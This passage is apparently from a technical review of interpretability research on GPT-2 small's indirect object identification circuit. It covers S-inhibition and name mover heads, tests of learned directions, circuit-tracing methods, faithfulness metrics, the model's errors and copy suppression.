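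Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP might contain two real position signals that cancel. They consider this unlikely, partly because the same reasoning would imply that almost every MLP between two communicating heads has a hidden role. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS, co-wrote both the reply and the conference version by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

### Later arguments about learned directions

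*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats this as a problem of unusual activations. A dormant direction doesn't vary across inputs, so any patch that changes it puts the model in a state that no input produces.

Checking for unusual activations does not catch every misleading intervention. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which both directions vary normally. Suppose one direction records the gender of a sentence's subject and another controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. An intervention that links them can make "woman" produce a plural verb, although the model has no such rule. They used DAS, with linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations, to find such links in syntactic agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that passing intervention tests is necessary for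 a feature to be faithful, but not sufficient.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains why a learned direction can have a larger effect than the whole activation. As long as the output responds roughly linearly, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. Training that keeps rewarding larger effects favours such parts, and changing the training target removed most of the excess in the paper's experiments.

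By the same reasoning, the rest of the MLP activation lowers the IOI score by about 55 percentage points, and the rest of the stream lowers it by about 17. Part of the trained stream direction's score may therefore come from its training, which rewarded a larger change in logit difference. The gradient direction's score of 111.5% is the safer estimate of how much one direction contributes, because that direction had no such training and its score is below the 123.6% for the whole stream.

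### The scores for the directions from the weights

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo and colleagues responded to the criticism by patching the directions they had found in the S-inhibition heads' weights between minimally different IOI prompts. They report an FLDD of 97.5% and an interchange accuracy of 35%. They quote corresponding scores of −8% and 0.0% for a baseline, and 111.5% and 45.1% for a single vector optimised using the gradient.

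The first pair of quoted figures is for the whole layer-8 MLP, which contributes little to the task, so almost any direction involved in the position signal would score higher. The second pair is for the direction calculated from the name movers' attention. The direction that DAS trained on the output scored higher than that one, at 140.7% and 74.8%. Merullo and colleagues also patched several directions together, whereas each of these figures is for one direction.

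The whole residual stream is a better reference than the MLP. If the prompts are comparable, the weight-derived directions produce about four fifths of the residual stream's FLDD. On average, they remove almost all of the model's preference for Mary without making it clearly prefer John. This supports Merullo and colleagues' view that the directions are a main route for the position signal, though other routes may also carry it.

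A high score could not have ruled out an illusion, because misleading directions can also score well. The source of these directions is stronger evidence against one, because they came from the weights of the heads that write and read the signal rather than from training on the model's answers. The patches also use values that the heads produce on real prompts, whereas the earlier steering test used multiples of up to 200.

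### Where the model writes and reads the position signal

Both sides of the dispute found the position signal in the residual stream. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, the direction trained in the residual stream reached an interchange accuracy of 70% and the MLP direction reached 4%, close to the original results. Accuracy in the residual stream rose from about 11% before layer 8 to about 69% after it. Layer 8's attention output alone reached about 48%.

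No single head in layer 8 scored above 0%, and heads 8.6 and 8.10 together scored less than 20%. Wu and colleagues trained a direction across all but one of the heads in the layer, and accuracy fell most when they left out 8.6 or 8.10. In layer 7, leaving out 7.3 or 7.9 had the largest effect. These four are the S-inhibition heads, and the low scores for single heads suggest that the signal depends on several heads together. *MIB* allows for this by searching for the position variable in every subset of the four.

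Makelov and colleagues measured how much each head and MLP writes along the trained stream direction, and found that only the S-inhibition heads' contributions differed between the two name orders. Wu and colleagues looked for the same information in the inputs to the layer-9 heads' queries, and leaving out head 9.9 lowered accuracy most. The position signal in the stream therefore has known writers and at least one known reader, while the MLP direction has neither.

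These experiments don't test the token signal, since both prompts in each of the scored pairs repeat the same name.

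## What other tracing methods find at the name movers' queries

Path patching identified the four S-inhibition heads, and most later studies started from that list, so they would tend to miss anything the original search missed. Several newer methods start at the name movers and work backwards without the list, mostly using a single run of the model. They find S-inhibition heads in the name movers' queries, but they rank the four heads differently and find much else that reaches the same queries.

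### Keeping the terms that build the score

Every earlier head contributes a term to a name mover's attention score, and many of these terms are large. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) added up each earlier head's contributions to the queries of heads 9.9 and 10.0 at END. Many heads had high totals, and the S-inhibition heads did not stand out.

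They therefore split the score more finely, by applying singular value decomposition to the later head's QK matrix:

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_{k=0}^{63} (x_i^\top u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k^\top x_j)$$

Here $u_k$ is a direction on the query side and $v_k$ is the matching direction on the key side. The formula leaves out the biases in GPT-2's queries and keys, which the method includes. On a typical prompt, a few of the 64 terms are large and positive, and the rest mostly cancel out.

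Franco and Crovella find the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less, treat it as noise, and keep the other terms. Suppose the terms are 8, 5, 2, 1, −1 and −3, which give a score of 12. The last four add up to −1, and including the 5 would make the sum positive. The rule therefore keeps 8 and 5, which add up to 13, close to the full score. In GPT-2 small, the rule usually keeps 20 terms or fewer, and often only two or three.

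An earlier head's contribution is then the amount it writes along the remaining query-side directions, each weighted by $\sqrt{\sigma_k}$. After this filtering, head 8.6 stands out as an input to both 9.9 and 10.0, and heads 7.3 and 7.9 are also visible for 9.9. The paper does not highlight the fourth S-inhibition head, 8.10, here. Yet when Wang and colleagues put the S-inhibition heads back into their circuit one at a time, 8.10 restored the most performance and 7.3 the least.

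Franco and Crovella then traced a graph over 256 IOI prompts, starting at the three name movers. At each step they kept the smallest set of earlier heads that supplied at least 70% of the contributions, and continued from those that gave more than half of their attention to a single token. They kept only the connections that occurred more than 170 times, which left 21 heads. Of these, 11 are in the published circuit, a precision of 11/21, or 0.52. The trace could reach only 16 of the 26 published heads, because the negative and backup heads do not feed the name movers in that circuit, so its recall is 11/16, or 0.69. Both figures are slightly high, since the 11 presumably include the three name movers where the trace began.

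A head that the trace finds outside the published circuit may still contribute to the task. For example, head 2.8, which attends to the verb and feeds 8.6, appears in the unfiltered graph, and removing its signals changes the model's performance. The trace also follows the name movers' keys, which Wang and colleagues had set aside. The key-side directions that 9.9 uses separate names from other words, which may help explain why the name movers attend to names at all. The original search could not detect this.

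To test individual connections, Franco and Crovella subtracted an earlier head's signal from the input to one later head, without editing any other head's input. Removing signals from 10.0's query lowered the logit difference, and doubling them raised it. The edited input vector generally had a cosine similarity above 0.999 to the original, so these edits change the input much less than steering with large multiples of a direction does.

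Removing head 9.6's incoming signals reduced its attention score, as expected, but improved the model's performance. Franco and Crovella suggest that 9.6 has a different role from the other name movers. Makelov and colleagues found that the name 9.6 writes at END lowers the IO's score in head 10.0, so another possibility is that weakening 9.6 lets later heads do more.

The filter is poorly suited to inhibition because it splits the score of the token that a head attends to and keeps only the positive terms. In the two-name example near the start, the earlier head raised Mary's weight only by lowering John's score, so splitting Mary's score would miss that head's effect. Franco and Crovella acknowledge that they left out negative terms, which matter when a head does not attend to a token. Head 8.6 may still stand out because, as Kissane and colleagues found, it raises the correct name's score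 when that name comes second.

### A separate circuit for each prompt

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) changed the method to measure attention after the softmax. Each candidate signal is now one earlier component's output along one singular direction.

1. Choose a head and a token to which it pays unusually strong attention.
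2. Estimate how much each candidate contributes to that attention weight, taking into account its effect on the scores of all competing tokens.
3. Remove the candidates in order, starting with the largest, until the weight falls below a threshold.
4. Treat the removed candidates as the signals, and repeat the process for the heads that wrote them.

The threshold for the IOI task is 2.5 divided by the number of tokens the head can attend to, which is about 0.18 at END in a 14-token sentence. In the two-name example, the earlier head now receives credit because removing its vector returns Mary's weight to 0.50.

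The circuits are also smaller, averaging 154 connections on IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, compared with 639 for an intermediate version of the method. The new version handles rotary models more simply. The intermediate version needed a different QK matrix for each distance between tokens, whereas the new one applies each position's rotation to the vectors that enter a head, so one matrix works for all distances. The team traced circuits in GPT-2 small, Pythia and Gemma-2 2B.

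Franco and colleagues traced a circuit for every prompt the model answered correctly, then grouped the circuits by how many connections they shared. GPT-2 small's circuits split cleanly into two groups, one for prompts with the IO first and one for prompts with the subject first. Within each group, the 15 sentence templates made no clear difference. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, the circuits formed many smaller groups that followed the wording of the templates.

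The team then compared a typical circuit from each of GPT-2 small's two groups. Many heads receive similar query-side signals in both circuits, but the signals to head 9.9 point in partly opposite directions (their cosine similarity is negative). We would expect this from a position signal that changes sign with the order of the names. Averaging over both orders, as Wang and colleagues did, can show that 9.9's query depends on the S-inhibition heads, but it hides this difference between the signals.

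The team also had a language model describe each signal based on the texts where it was strongest. In one prompt where the subject comes first, "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads write a feature at "Kelly" that the language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes the matching feature at "to", and 9.9 then attends to "Kelly". When the correct name comes first, this feature can't identify that name, and the signals have vaguer descriptions, such as tokens that complete a structure.

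The first of these accounts agrees well with Kissane and colleagues' autoencoder results, although "second item in a parallel pair" could describe either the order of the names or the side of the conjunction. Franco and colleagues call the descriptions suggestive but not conclusive. For GPT-2 small, 63% of 13,406 signals passed a test of whether the description fitted the signal's strongest contexts better than random ones.

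### Ranking the inputs branch by branch

Chen and colleagues also work from a single run, but follow a head's query, key and value inputs separately. Their method passes credit for the output backwards through the model. At each attention head, it divides the credit equally among the three inputs, then divides each input's share among the earlier components in proportion to what they contributed.

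To check the link to the name movers, the team started from each of the three name movers on 100 prompts and ranked the earlier heads from layer 1 onwards. For each type of head, the table gives the median rank of the highest-ranked head and the share of the 300 rankings in which that type appeared.

| Type of earlier head | Query: rank | Query: appears | Key: rank | Key: appears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
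| S-inhibition | 1 | 100% | 10 | 48% |
| name mover | 2 | 33% | – | – |
| induction | 4 | 63% | 14 | 27% |
| previous token | 10 | 56% | 14 | 46% |
| duplicate token | 18 | 5% | 13 | 19% |

An S-inhibition head appeared in every query ranking, with a median rank of first. These heads appeared in fewer than half the key rankings, with a median rank of tenth, which supports Wang and colleagues' decision to set the keys aside. Name movers appeared in exactly a third of the query rankings because only head 10.0 has other name movers in an earlier layer.

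These ranks leave out layer 0. When Chen and colleagues included it, the S-inhibition heads' median rank in the query branch fell to third. The layer-0 heads contribute heavily to almost everything. To identify the contributions specific to the task, the team ran the same analysis on matched prompts with three unrelated names and measured how much less often each component appeared.

The components that Wang and colleagues identified in layers 2 to 6 appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often on these prompts. At layers 7 and 8, where the S-inhibition heads are, the drop was only about 15 points. Some components outside the published circuit appeared as much as 19 points less often, so this test barely distinguishes the S-inhibition heads from components outside the circuit.

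When no name repeats, head 8.6 still appeared in 91% of the rankings, but its share of all the credit reaching the name movers fell from 1.46% to 0.60%, a relative drop of 59%. The head therefore still contributes to the name movers' queries, but much less. A head can also write a different signal while receiving the same amount of credit, and path patching would detect that change.

### How contribution and causal effect can differ

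Suppose Mary's score is 10 and John's is 8, so Mary gets 0.88 of the attention the two names receive. One component adds 8 to both scores, and another adds 2 to Mary's alone.

| Component removed | Score, Mary | Score, John | Weight, Mary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 10 | 8 | 0.88 |
| the one that adds 8 to both | 2 | 0 | 0.88 |
| the one that adds 2 to Mary | 8 | 8 | 0.50 |

The first component supplies 80% of Mary's score, but removing it does not change the choice between the names, because the second component, which supplies the other 20%, accounts for the whole preference. In a real prompt, the first component might still matter by keeping the head's attention on names rather than other words.

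Chen and colleagues divide the credit in proportion to each component's share of the score, so a component of the first kind gets most of it. They suggest that the layer-0 heads behave this way, like a bias term present on every prompt. On the name movers' inputs, each of the five strongest layer-0 heads received between 9% and 13% of the credit, many times more than head 8.6 did.

Redundancy can produce the opposite mismatch, in which a head contributes a lot but removing it has little effect. Four heads supply the S-inhibition signal, so if one is removed, the other three still steer the name movers. Later heads may also compensate for the loss. Contribution and causal effect can differ because a contribution describes a single run, while a causal effect compares two runs and depends on what the experimenter changed between them.

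### What automated searches keep

Redundancy also affects methods that search for circuits automatically. Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of patching each connection, for all connections at once. It multiplies the change in the sender's output between two prompts by the gradient of the task measure at the receiver's input. This takes only a few passes through the model, but it assumes that the output responds linearly, and it scores each connection separately.

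*Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (the October 2025 paper that reported missing S-inhibition heads) compared attribution patching with edge pruning, which trains a mask over all connections together, and with a hybrid of the two. Each method had to remove about 94% of the connections in GPT-2 small. Attribution patching took 4 seconds, and its circuits had a logit difference of 3.13. Edge pruning took 2,921 seconds and reached 3.48. The hybrid, which kept all four S-inhibition heads, took 1,579 seconds and reached 3.42. A circuit can lose some of the S-inhibition heads and still perform most of the task, so its score is a poor way to detect that they are missing.

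The failure depends on how much the method has to remove and what it ranks. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) ranked whole heads and MLPs instead of connections. Three versions of attribution patching placed many of the published name movers and S-inhibition heads among their top 15 components. The paper also tested ACDC, which removes connections one at a time; IBCircuit, which trains a mask; and CD-T, which splits activations into relevant and irrelevant parts.

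The next table gives two faithfulness scores for each method's circuit. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model. For everything outside the circuit, the patching score uses activations from a contrasting prompt, and the ablation score uses zeros. The last column shows how many of 15 published heads were among the method's top 15 components.

| Method | Patching score | Zero-ablation score | Published heads found |
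| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| attribution patching | 1.00 | 0.88 | 60% |
| with integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.70 | 60% |
| with an adaptive path | 1.00 | 0.22 | 67% |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 13% |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 33% |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0% |

CD-T scores well on both tests, although its top 15 components include no published heads and 12 of them are MLPs. The scored circuit contains more than these 15 components, so it may include lower-ranked S-inhibition heads. But a high score does not establish that a method gave those heads an important role. ACDC's scores are low partly because the test forced its variable-sized circuits to a fixed size.

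### Scores for the whole circuit

Wang and colleagues used similar tests on their own circuit. To measure faithfulness, they mean-ablated all heads outside the circuit and compared the logit difference with the full model's. The gap was 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance. A smaller circuit had a gap of only 0.1, so it did at least as well by this measure even though it left out all the backup and negative heads, which affect the task.

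Faithfulness can miss such omissions because a model may contain two parallel mechanisms, either of which is enough. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness. For any set of heads $K$ in the circuit $C$, they compared the logit difference $F$ after removing $K$ from the circuit with the result of removing $K$ from the full model $M$:

$$\text{incompleteness} = |F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

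If the full model has a second mechanism that the circuit lacks, removing the first will damage the circuit much more than the model. The gap between the two was small when the team removed a random set of heads or all heads of one type. But when they built the removed set $K$ one head at a time to maximize the gap, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's normal logit difference. Most of the sets built this way mixed several types of head, and the team could not interpret them. The circuit therefore does not fully predict how the model behaves when heads are removed.

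Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed that even the basic faithfulness score depends heavily on how the experimenter removes the rest of the model. They list six choices:

- the size of the units, such as layers, heads or neurons
- whether to alter whole components, single connections or complete paths
- the replacement value
- the token positions to alter
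- whether to destroy the signal in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to alter the circuit or everything outside it

No two of the seven earlier studies they compared made the same choices. These choices can greatly affect a circuit's score. In the table from Seth and colleagues, the adaptive-path version's circuit scores 1.00 with one replacement value and 0.22 with another.

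The choice between testing components and testing connections matters most for the link between S-inhibition heads and name movers. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by removing whole heads. In that test, a head in the circuit can send information to any later head in the circuit through the later head's query, key or value. For example, an induction head could write directly into a name mover's query, although the published diagram has no such connection. The MLPs also stayed active, so they could pass signals between the heads. The 87% therefore shows that the selected heads can do most of the task with the MLPs' help, but not that they communicate along the routes in the diagram. Miller and colleagues recommend stating claims about a circuit precisely, because the method of removal partly defines the task that the circuit has to perform.

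The replacement value also determines which mechanisms a circuit needs. When the replacements are averages over prompts with three names, a circuit can score well without the heads that make the model expect a name, even if the name movers' queries depend on those heads.

The completeness test suggests that heads outside the circuit do not readily replace the S-inhibition heads as a group. Removing all four from the circuit left a logit difference of 0.24. The gap between circuit and model was small when Wang and colleagues removed any one type of head, so the full model must also have lost most of its preference for Mary. But removing a head cuts all its connections, so attributing the loss to the name movers' queries requires changing those queries alone, as path patching does, or subtracting the signal at a single name mover's input, as Franco and Crovella did.

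## How the account fares on prompts it was not built from

Wang and colleagues summarise their circuit as a three-step algorithm: find the names that have already occurred (Mary, John, John), drop any name that occurs more than once, and output the remaining name. On ordinary IOI prompts only one name repeats, so the algorithm always gives the right answer. When both names repeat, the second step removes both, leaving nothing to output.

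A human reader can easily tell that "John and Mary went to the store. Mary was tired. John gave a drink to" should continue with Mary, because John is the one giving. Both names are repeated, so prompts like this can show whether GPT-2 small avoids every repeated name or only some of them.

### A sentence that repeats the right name

Wang and colleagues ran this test themselves. They inserted one of five short sentences, each beginning with the IO name, between the opening clause and the sentence about giving. As a control, they inserted the same sentences with the subject's name instead, so that John occurs three times and Mary once.

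| Prompts | Logit difference | Probability of the right name | Wrong name preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| standard | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| extra sentence about John | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| extra sentence about Mary | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The extra sentence does no harm in itself, since the model does slightly better when that sentence is about John. Repeating Mary removes about two thirds of the model's preference for her. The algorithm correctly predicts that these prompts are difficult, but it overstates the difficulty. If the model dropped both names, the logit difference would be close to zero, but the model still prefers Mary on more than three quarters of the prompts.

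Wang and colleagues also noticed that the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as to S2 on these prompts. The heads may then write a signal against each name, and the two signals would partly cancel in the name movers' queries. The team did not test this by patching, and they say they do not fully understand what happens on these prompts. They also concede that someone could have thought of the prompts without knowing the circuit.

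### A park named Mary

In August 2026, an experimenter repeated the IO name in a less prominent place, using prompts of the form "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to". Each prompt was matched with one that replaced the repeated name with a neutral word, as in "Cedar Park". Eight templates and 16 pairs of names gave 128 matched pairs of prompts.

The extra "Mary" lowered the logit difference by only 0.23 on average, and accuracy fell from 95.4% to 94.5%. The effect varied a lot between pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.84. If the pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the average drop would run from about 0.08 to 0.38. But the pairs share eight templates, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

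The duplicate token heads detected the repetition, so a failure to detect it does not explain the small effect. They gave 0.53 to 0.57 of their attention from the extra "Mary" to the first "Mary", about as much as they give when the subject repeats, and almost none to that position from "Cedar". But the S-inhibition heads mostly kept attending to S2. One did not shift at all, and two moved noticeably towards the extra "Mary" while still attending more to S2. The name movers still attended mostly to the IO.

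So a duplicate token head can detect a repeated name without the model avoiding that name. The experiment can't show much more about the mechanism, because it changed the prompts without intervening inside the model. The drop of 0.23 may not have come through the name movers' queries. The negative heads shifted towards the extra "Mary" much more than the name movers did, which would lower that name's score directly. This could account for some of the drop even if the S-inhibition signal stayed the same.

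During training, a model can also detect a repeated name but fail to avoid it. *Detection Without Suppression* followed the IOI task through 15 training runs, in which accuracy fell below chance before it recovered. During this dip in Pythia's 160-million-parameter model, a linear classifier applied to the vector at S2 identified whether the name was a repeat with 99% accuracy, while the model's accuracy on the task was 41%. The classifier's score calls for some caution, because it reached about 89% even on a model with random weights.

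Patching gives better evidence that the model used the information. During the dip, replacing the vector at S2 with one from a prompt without a repeated name raised the logit difference by 0.94. After the recovery, the same replacement lowered it by 4.13. The information at S2 therefore first pushed the model towards the repeated name and later away from it, so the effect of a repetition on the answer depends on how the later components have learned to use it.

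### Why one extra mention matters more than another

The formula for the token and position signals can be used to estimate how far apart the two results are. Including its small constant, it predicts a logit difference of 3.58 on standard prompts, of which 3.30 comes from the S-inhibition heads. Their net signal against John would have to fall to about 29% of its usual strength to bring the total down to 1.23, but only to about 93% to produce a drop of 0.23. These estimates are rough because they assume that the whole effect runs through these heads, and because the formula comes from prompts where only one name repeats.

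Where the extra "Mary" appears may explain the gap. In Wang and colleagues' prompts, it begins a sentence, as "John" does at S2 in many of the templates. In the park prompts, it follows "went to". The vector at the extra "Mary" can't reflect the word "Park", which comes later, but it can reflect whether the name begins a sentence. If the S-inhibition heads attend mostly to repeated names that begin a sentence or clause, they would often attend to the extra "Mary" in "Mary was tired" and seldom to the one in "went to Mary Park".

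This is a guess, and the prompts differ in other ways. For example, the inserted sentence puts more words between the two mentions of Mary. The park prompts were also harder for the model to begin with, since it got 4.6% of the control prompts wrong, compared with 0.7% of Wang and colleagues' standard ones. A better test would move the same extra "Mary" between the two places, otherwise changing the prompt as little as possible. Patching the S-inhibition heads' contribution to the name movers' queries would then show how much of the difference passes through that link.

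The experiments count against the idea that any repeated name triggers the S-inhibition heads. The output of these heads depends on where they attend, and repetition is only one of the things that determine this. That they attend little to an extra "Mary" is not evidence that their output fails to steer the name movers.

### How the circuit can do better than the model

Researchers have also run the published circuit on prompts that mention the IO two or three times. The three-step algorithm should fail on these prompts, but the circuit outperformed the full model on them. The explanation, known as S2 hacking, does not apply to standard IOI prompts. The positions at which the circuit keeps each head suggest how S2 hacking works.

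1. The circuit keeps the duplicate token and induction heads only at S2. At every other position, it replaces their outputs with averages over prompts in which no name repeats.
2. At the extra "Mary", these heads therefore add nothing to say that she is a repeat. At S2 they mark John as a repeat in the usual way.
3. The S-inhibition heads find the mark of a repetition only at S2, so they write a signal mainly against John.
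4. The name movers attend to Mary.

In the full model, the duplicate token heads also respond at the extra "Mary", and the S-inhibition heads can use that information. The circuit does better only because it can't detect this repetition, which lowers the full model's performance. This difference is a fault in the circuit as an explanation of the model, even though it would improve a score based on correct answers.

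The researchers searched for new circuits on these prompts and found all the same heads, with added connections only from the extra tokens. The overlap in connections with the original circuit was 92% for prompts with two mentions of the IO and 85% for prompts with three. The full model therefore seems to handle the extra mentions with the same heads, and the original circuit leaves out some of their inputs.

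We can't expect this much reuse in general. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) traced circuits in GPT-2 small for subject-verb agreement, the choice between forms like "is" and "are". The circuits fell into two groups according to the template, with almost no overlap between them. Even when components recur, they may carry different information. Franco and colleagues traced the IOI task in four languages and found that the circuits shared components, but the signals between those components were often specific to one language.

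### The object being given

The three-step algorithm ignores everything except the names. If it were a full description, changing what John gave Mary from a drink to a bone or a kiss would make no difference.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the ordinary IOI prompts on which the published circuit differs most from the full model. They combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 others that supplied the replacement activations, and compared the two sets of next-token probabilities using the KL divergence, which is zero when the sets are identical. The average was 5.15 and the worst case 14.64. Many of the worst cases involved a romantic object, a kiss or a necklace. The team suggested that parts of the model outside the circuit become active only in such contexts.

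The KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary, so it can be large even when the circuit and the model choose the same name. Some of the divergence may come from the test itself, because the replacement activations often came from prompts about a different object and place. The data included only eight objects, too few to show whether romance is what matters.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, found an even sharper contrast. Out of 300 prompts, GPT-2 small failed 42 of the 45 in which the object was "the keys", but only 19 of the other 255. Across five random samples of prompts, the failure rate for "the keys" was between 75% and 93%.

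Moghadasi and Ghaderi let the model continue the text and counted a success only if the first word was the IO name, so these failures may include words other than the wrong name. A continuation such as "the", as in "gave the keys to the driver", would count as a failure even if the model strongly preferred Mary to John. Their overall accuracy of 79.7% is therefore not comparable with Wang and colleagues' 99.3%, which is based on comparing only the two names.

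The sparse autoencoder feature that best predicted failure had the label "cryptographic keys", which suggests that the model confused two meanings of "keys". But removing the feature from the residual stream did not improve accuracy on these prompts, which went from 6.7% to 4.4%. It was also the best predictor in only one of the five samples. So the object affects what GPT-2 small predicts, but this study does not show whether it affects the choice between the names.

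### Prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, counted only cases where the model gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. This happened on 884 of 100,000 standard IOI prompts. One example is "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", where the model gives Courtney a higher logit than Sara. Each of these prompts repeats only one name, so the three-step algorithm would produce the right name for all of them.

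With mean ablation, the published circuit chose the same name as the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those the model got wrong. On the rest of the model's errors, the circuit chose the correct name. This barely affects ordinary scores because the model makes so few errors. A circuit that was always correct would still agree with the model 99.1% of the time.

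The model's errors tend to be close calls that a small disturbance could reverse, so Zhang and colleagues compared them with equally close correct answers. The circuit still matched 94.9% of these correct answers but only 14.8% of the errors. Under the same ablation, circuits found by automated methods reproduced between 11% and 42% of the errors, even though these methods were designed to match the model's whole output and not just its correct answers.

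The team then tried adding heads at particular positions to the published circuit, and kept 63 additions that reproduced the model's errors without spoiling many correct answers. On 26,000 new prompts, the model made 225 errors. The published circuit reproduced 14% of them and the extended one 75%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Raising the subject's logit by a fixed amount, with the same loss of correct answers, reproduced only 20% of the errors. The additions therefore capture something about which prompts cause errors, not just a general pull towards the repeated name.

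Zhang and colleagues examined the 137 recovered errors with several interventions.

| Intervention | Result | Prompts (of 137) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| put the extended circuit's S-inhibition signal into the published circuit's name mover queries | the published circuit now makes the model's error | 120 |
| put the extended circuit's name mover keys at the IO into the published circuit | the published circuit now makes the model's error | 35 |
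| replace information about the object with that for "snack" | the extended circuit now gives the right name | 107 |
| the same, with the S-inhibition outputs held fixed | the extended circuit still gives the right name | 39 |

In the first intervention, the team patched only the part of the signal that the S-inhibition heads pick up at S2, and left all keys and values unchanged. The receiving heads included the three main name movers and the negative and backup heads. The published circuit already contains all of these heads, and it makes the same mistake as the model once their queries receive the altered signal. This is strong evidence for the query link from prompts on which the original account fails.

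The last two interventions show that the signal depends on more than the repeated name. The prompt still contained "bone", but the added heads passed on what they would have read from "snack". This corrected 107 of the errors, and 68 of those corrections disappeared when the S-inhibition outputs were held fixed. So for about half of the 137 errors, the object affects the answer by changing what the S-inhibition heads write. Zhang and colleagues did not identify which property of the object matters.

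Wang and colleagues could hardly have found this with their method. Their path patching compared prompts that had different names but the same object, so the S-inhibition heads received the same information from the object in both runs. Their ablation then averaged over many objects within each template, which removed most of the information that heads outside the circuit carried about any particular object.

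The 137 errors are a selected group, since Zhang and colleagues chose the additions because they reproduced errors. Even the extended circuit does not explain another 56 of the model's 225 errors. On a further 5,200 prompts, the additions lowered the share of correct answers by 0.85 percentage points, a larger drop than before and above the limit the team had set.

The intervention on the keys also qualifies Wang and colleagues' early decision to set the keys aside. The key at the IO can't show which name will repeat, but it can make a name easier or harder to retrieve. The additions restored five layer-0 heads at the IO, and the outputs of these heads change the name movers' keys there. In one example, this made a name mover attend less to the right name, Katie, and a negative head attend more to it. Both changes favoured the wrong name, Vanessa. Changing the keys at any other position reproduced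 none of the errors. The two counts add up to 155, so at least 18 of the 137 errors can arise through either the queries or the keys.

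## How a copy suppression head detects the predicted token

On IOI prompts, heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to the right name and lower its logit, which makes GPT-2 small worse at the task. Training is unlikely to produce heads that only do harm, so these two probably help on other text. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. They concluded that the head mostly stops the model from repeating a word just because the word has already appeared.

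Their example is "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war". The process has three steps.

1. Components before head 10.7 copy "love" from earlier in the phrase. At "and", they write along its unembedding direction, so the model is about to predict "love" again.
2. This vector enters head 10.7's query at "and", and the head attends back to "love".
3. The head writes against the unembedding direction of "love", which lowers its logit.

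McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. Lowering one word's logit leaves more probability for the others. Suppose "love" has a logit of 5 and "war" a logit of 4.5, so "love" is about 1.6 times as likely as "war". If the head lowers the logit of "love" by 1, "war" becomes about 1.6 times as likely as "love".

The second step is query composition, but the signal is the model's current prediction, unlike the signal that S-inhibition heads write. A vector that would raise the logit of "love" at the output also makes head 10.7 attend to "love". Each token's unembedding direction is known in advance, so one can test this account by checking in the weights whether the head's query responds to that direction.

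### What the head does on ordinary text

McDougall and colleagues first looked for text where head 10.7 helps. They replaced its output with its average and measured the change in loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. The 5% of predictions where the head mattered most accounted for half of its total benefit. From these the team drew a sample, and 80% of the sample met three conditions:

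- Just before head 10.7, one of the model's ten likeliest predictions was a token already in the text.
- This token was among the two that the head attended to most.
- It was also among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

In one case, the model favoured a second "cocaine" after "cocaine and", but the next word in the text was "alcohol". The 80% figure comes from a sample containing only cases where the head was especially useful, so it does not describe the head's general behaviour.

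Most of the benefit comes directly from what head 10.7 writes to the output. Removing this direct effect raised the average loss of about 3.03 by 0.0102, while removing only the head's influence on later components raised it by 0.0016. Leaving the connection from 10.7 to 11.10 intact eliminated about half of that smaller increase. Head 11.10 also performs copy suppression, so once 10.7 has lowered the prediction of "love", 11.10 has less of it to respond to. Without this input, 11.10 presumably suppresses too much. The experiment changed everything that 11.10 receives from 10.7, so it did not isolate the effect on 11.10's query.

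To find out what head 10.7 writes, McDougall and colleagues calculated its effect on every logit when it attends to a single token. They represented that token by the output of the first MLP. Later layers seem to read a token's identity from this output, as had been suggested in TransformerLens. Deleting the original embedding from the residual stream just after this MLP slightly lowered the model's loss, from 3.047 to 3.044.

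For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten tokens the head suppressed most, and for 98.86% it was in the most suppressed 5%. Results were similar on real text. When the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of cases. Many of the exceptions in the vocabulary are function words such as "of", "the" and "that".

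The head also suppresses tokens closely related to the one it attends to. In 42% of the cases on real text, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed but did not come first. In 90% of these cases, the token that came first was a variant of the attended token, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons", or the same word with a capital letter or a space in front. Similar words have similar vectors, but McDougall and colleagues think this explains only part of the effect.

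### Testing the query in the weights

The team then asked which token the head would attend to if the model were predicting a single token $a$ and nothing else. For every pair of tokens they calculated

$$M_{ab} = u_a^\top W_{QK}\, m_b$$

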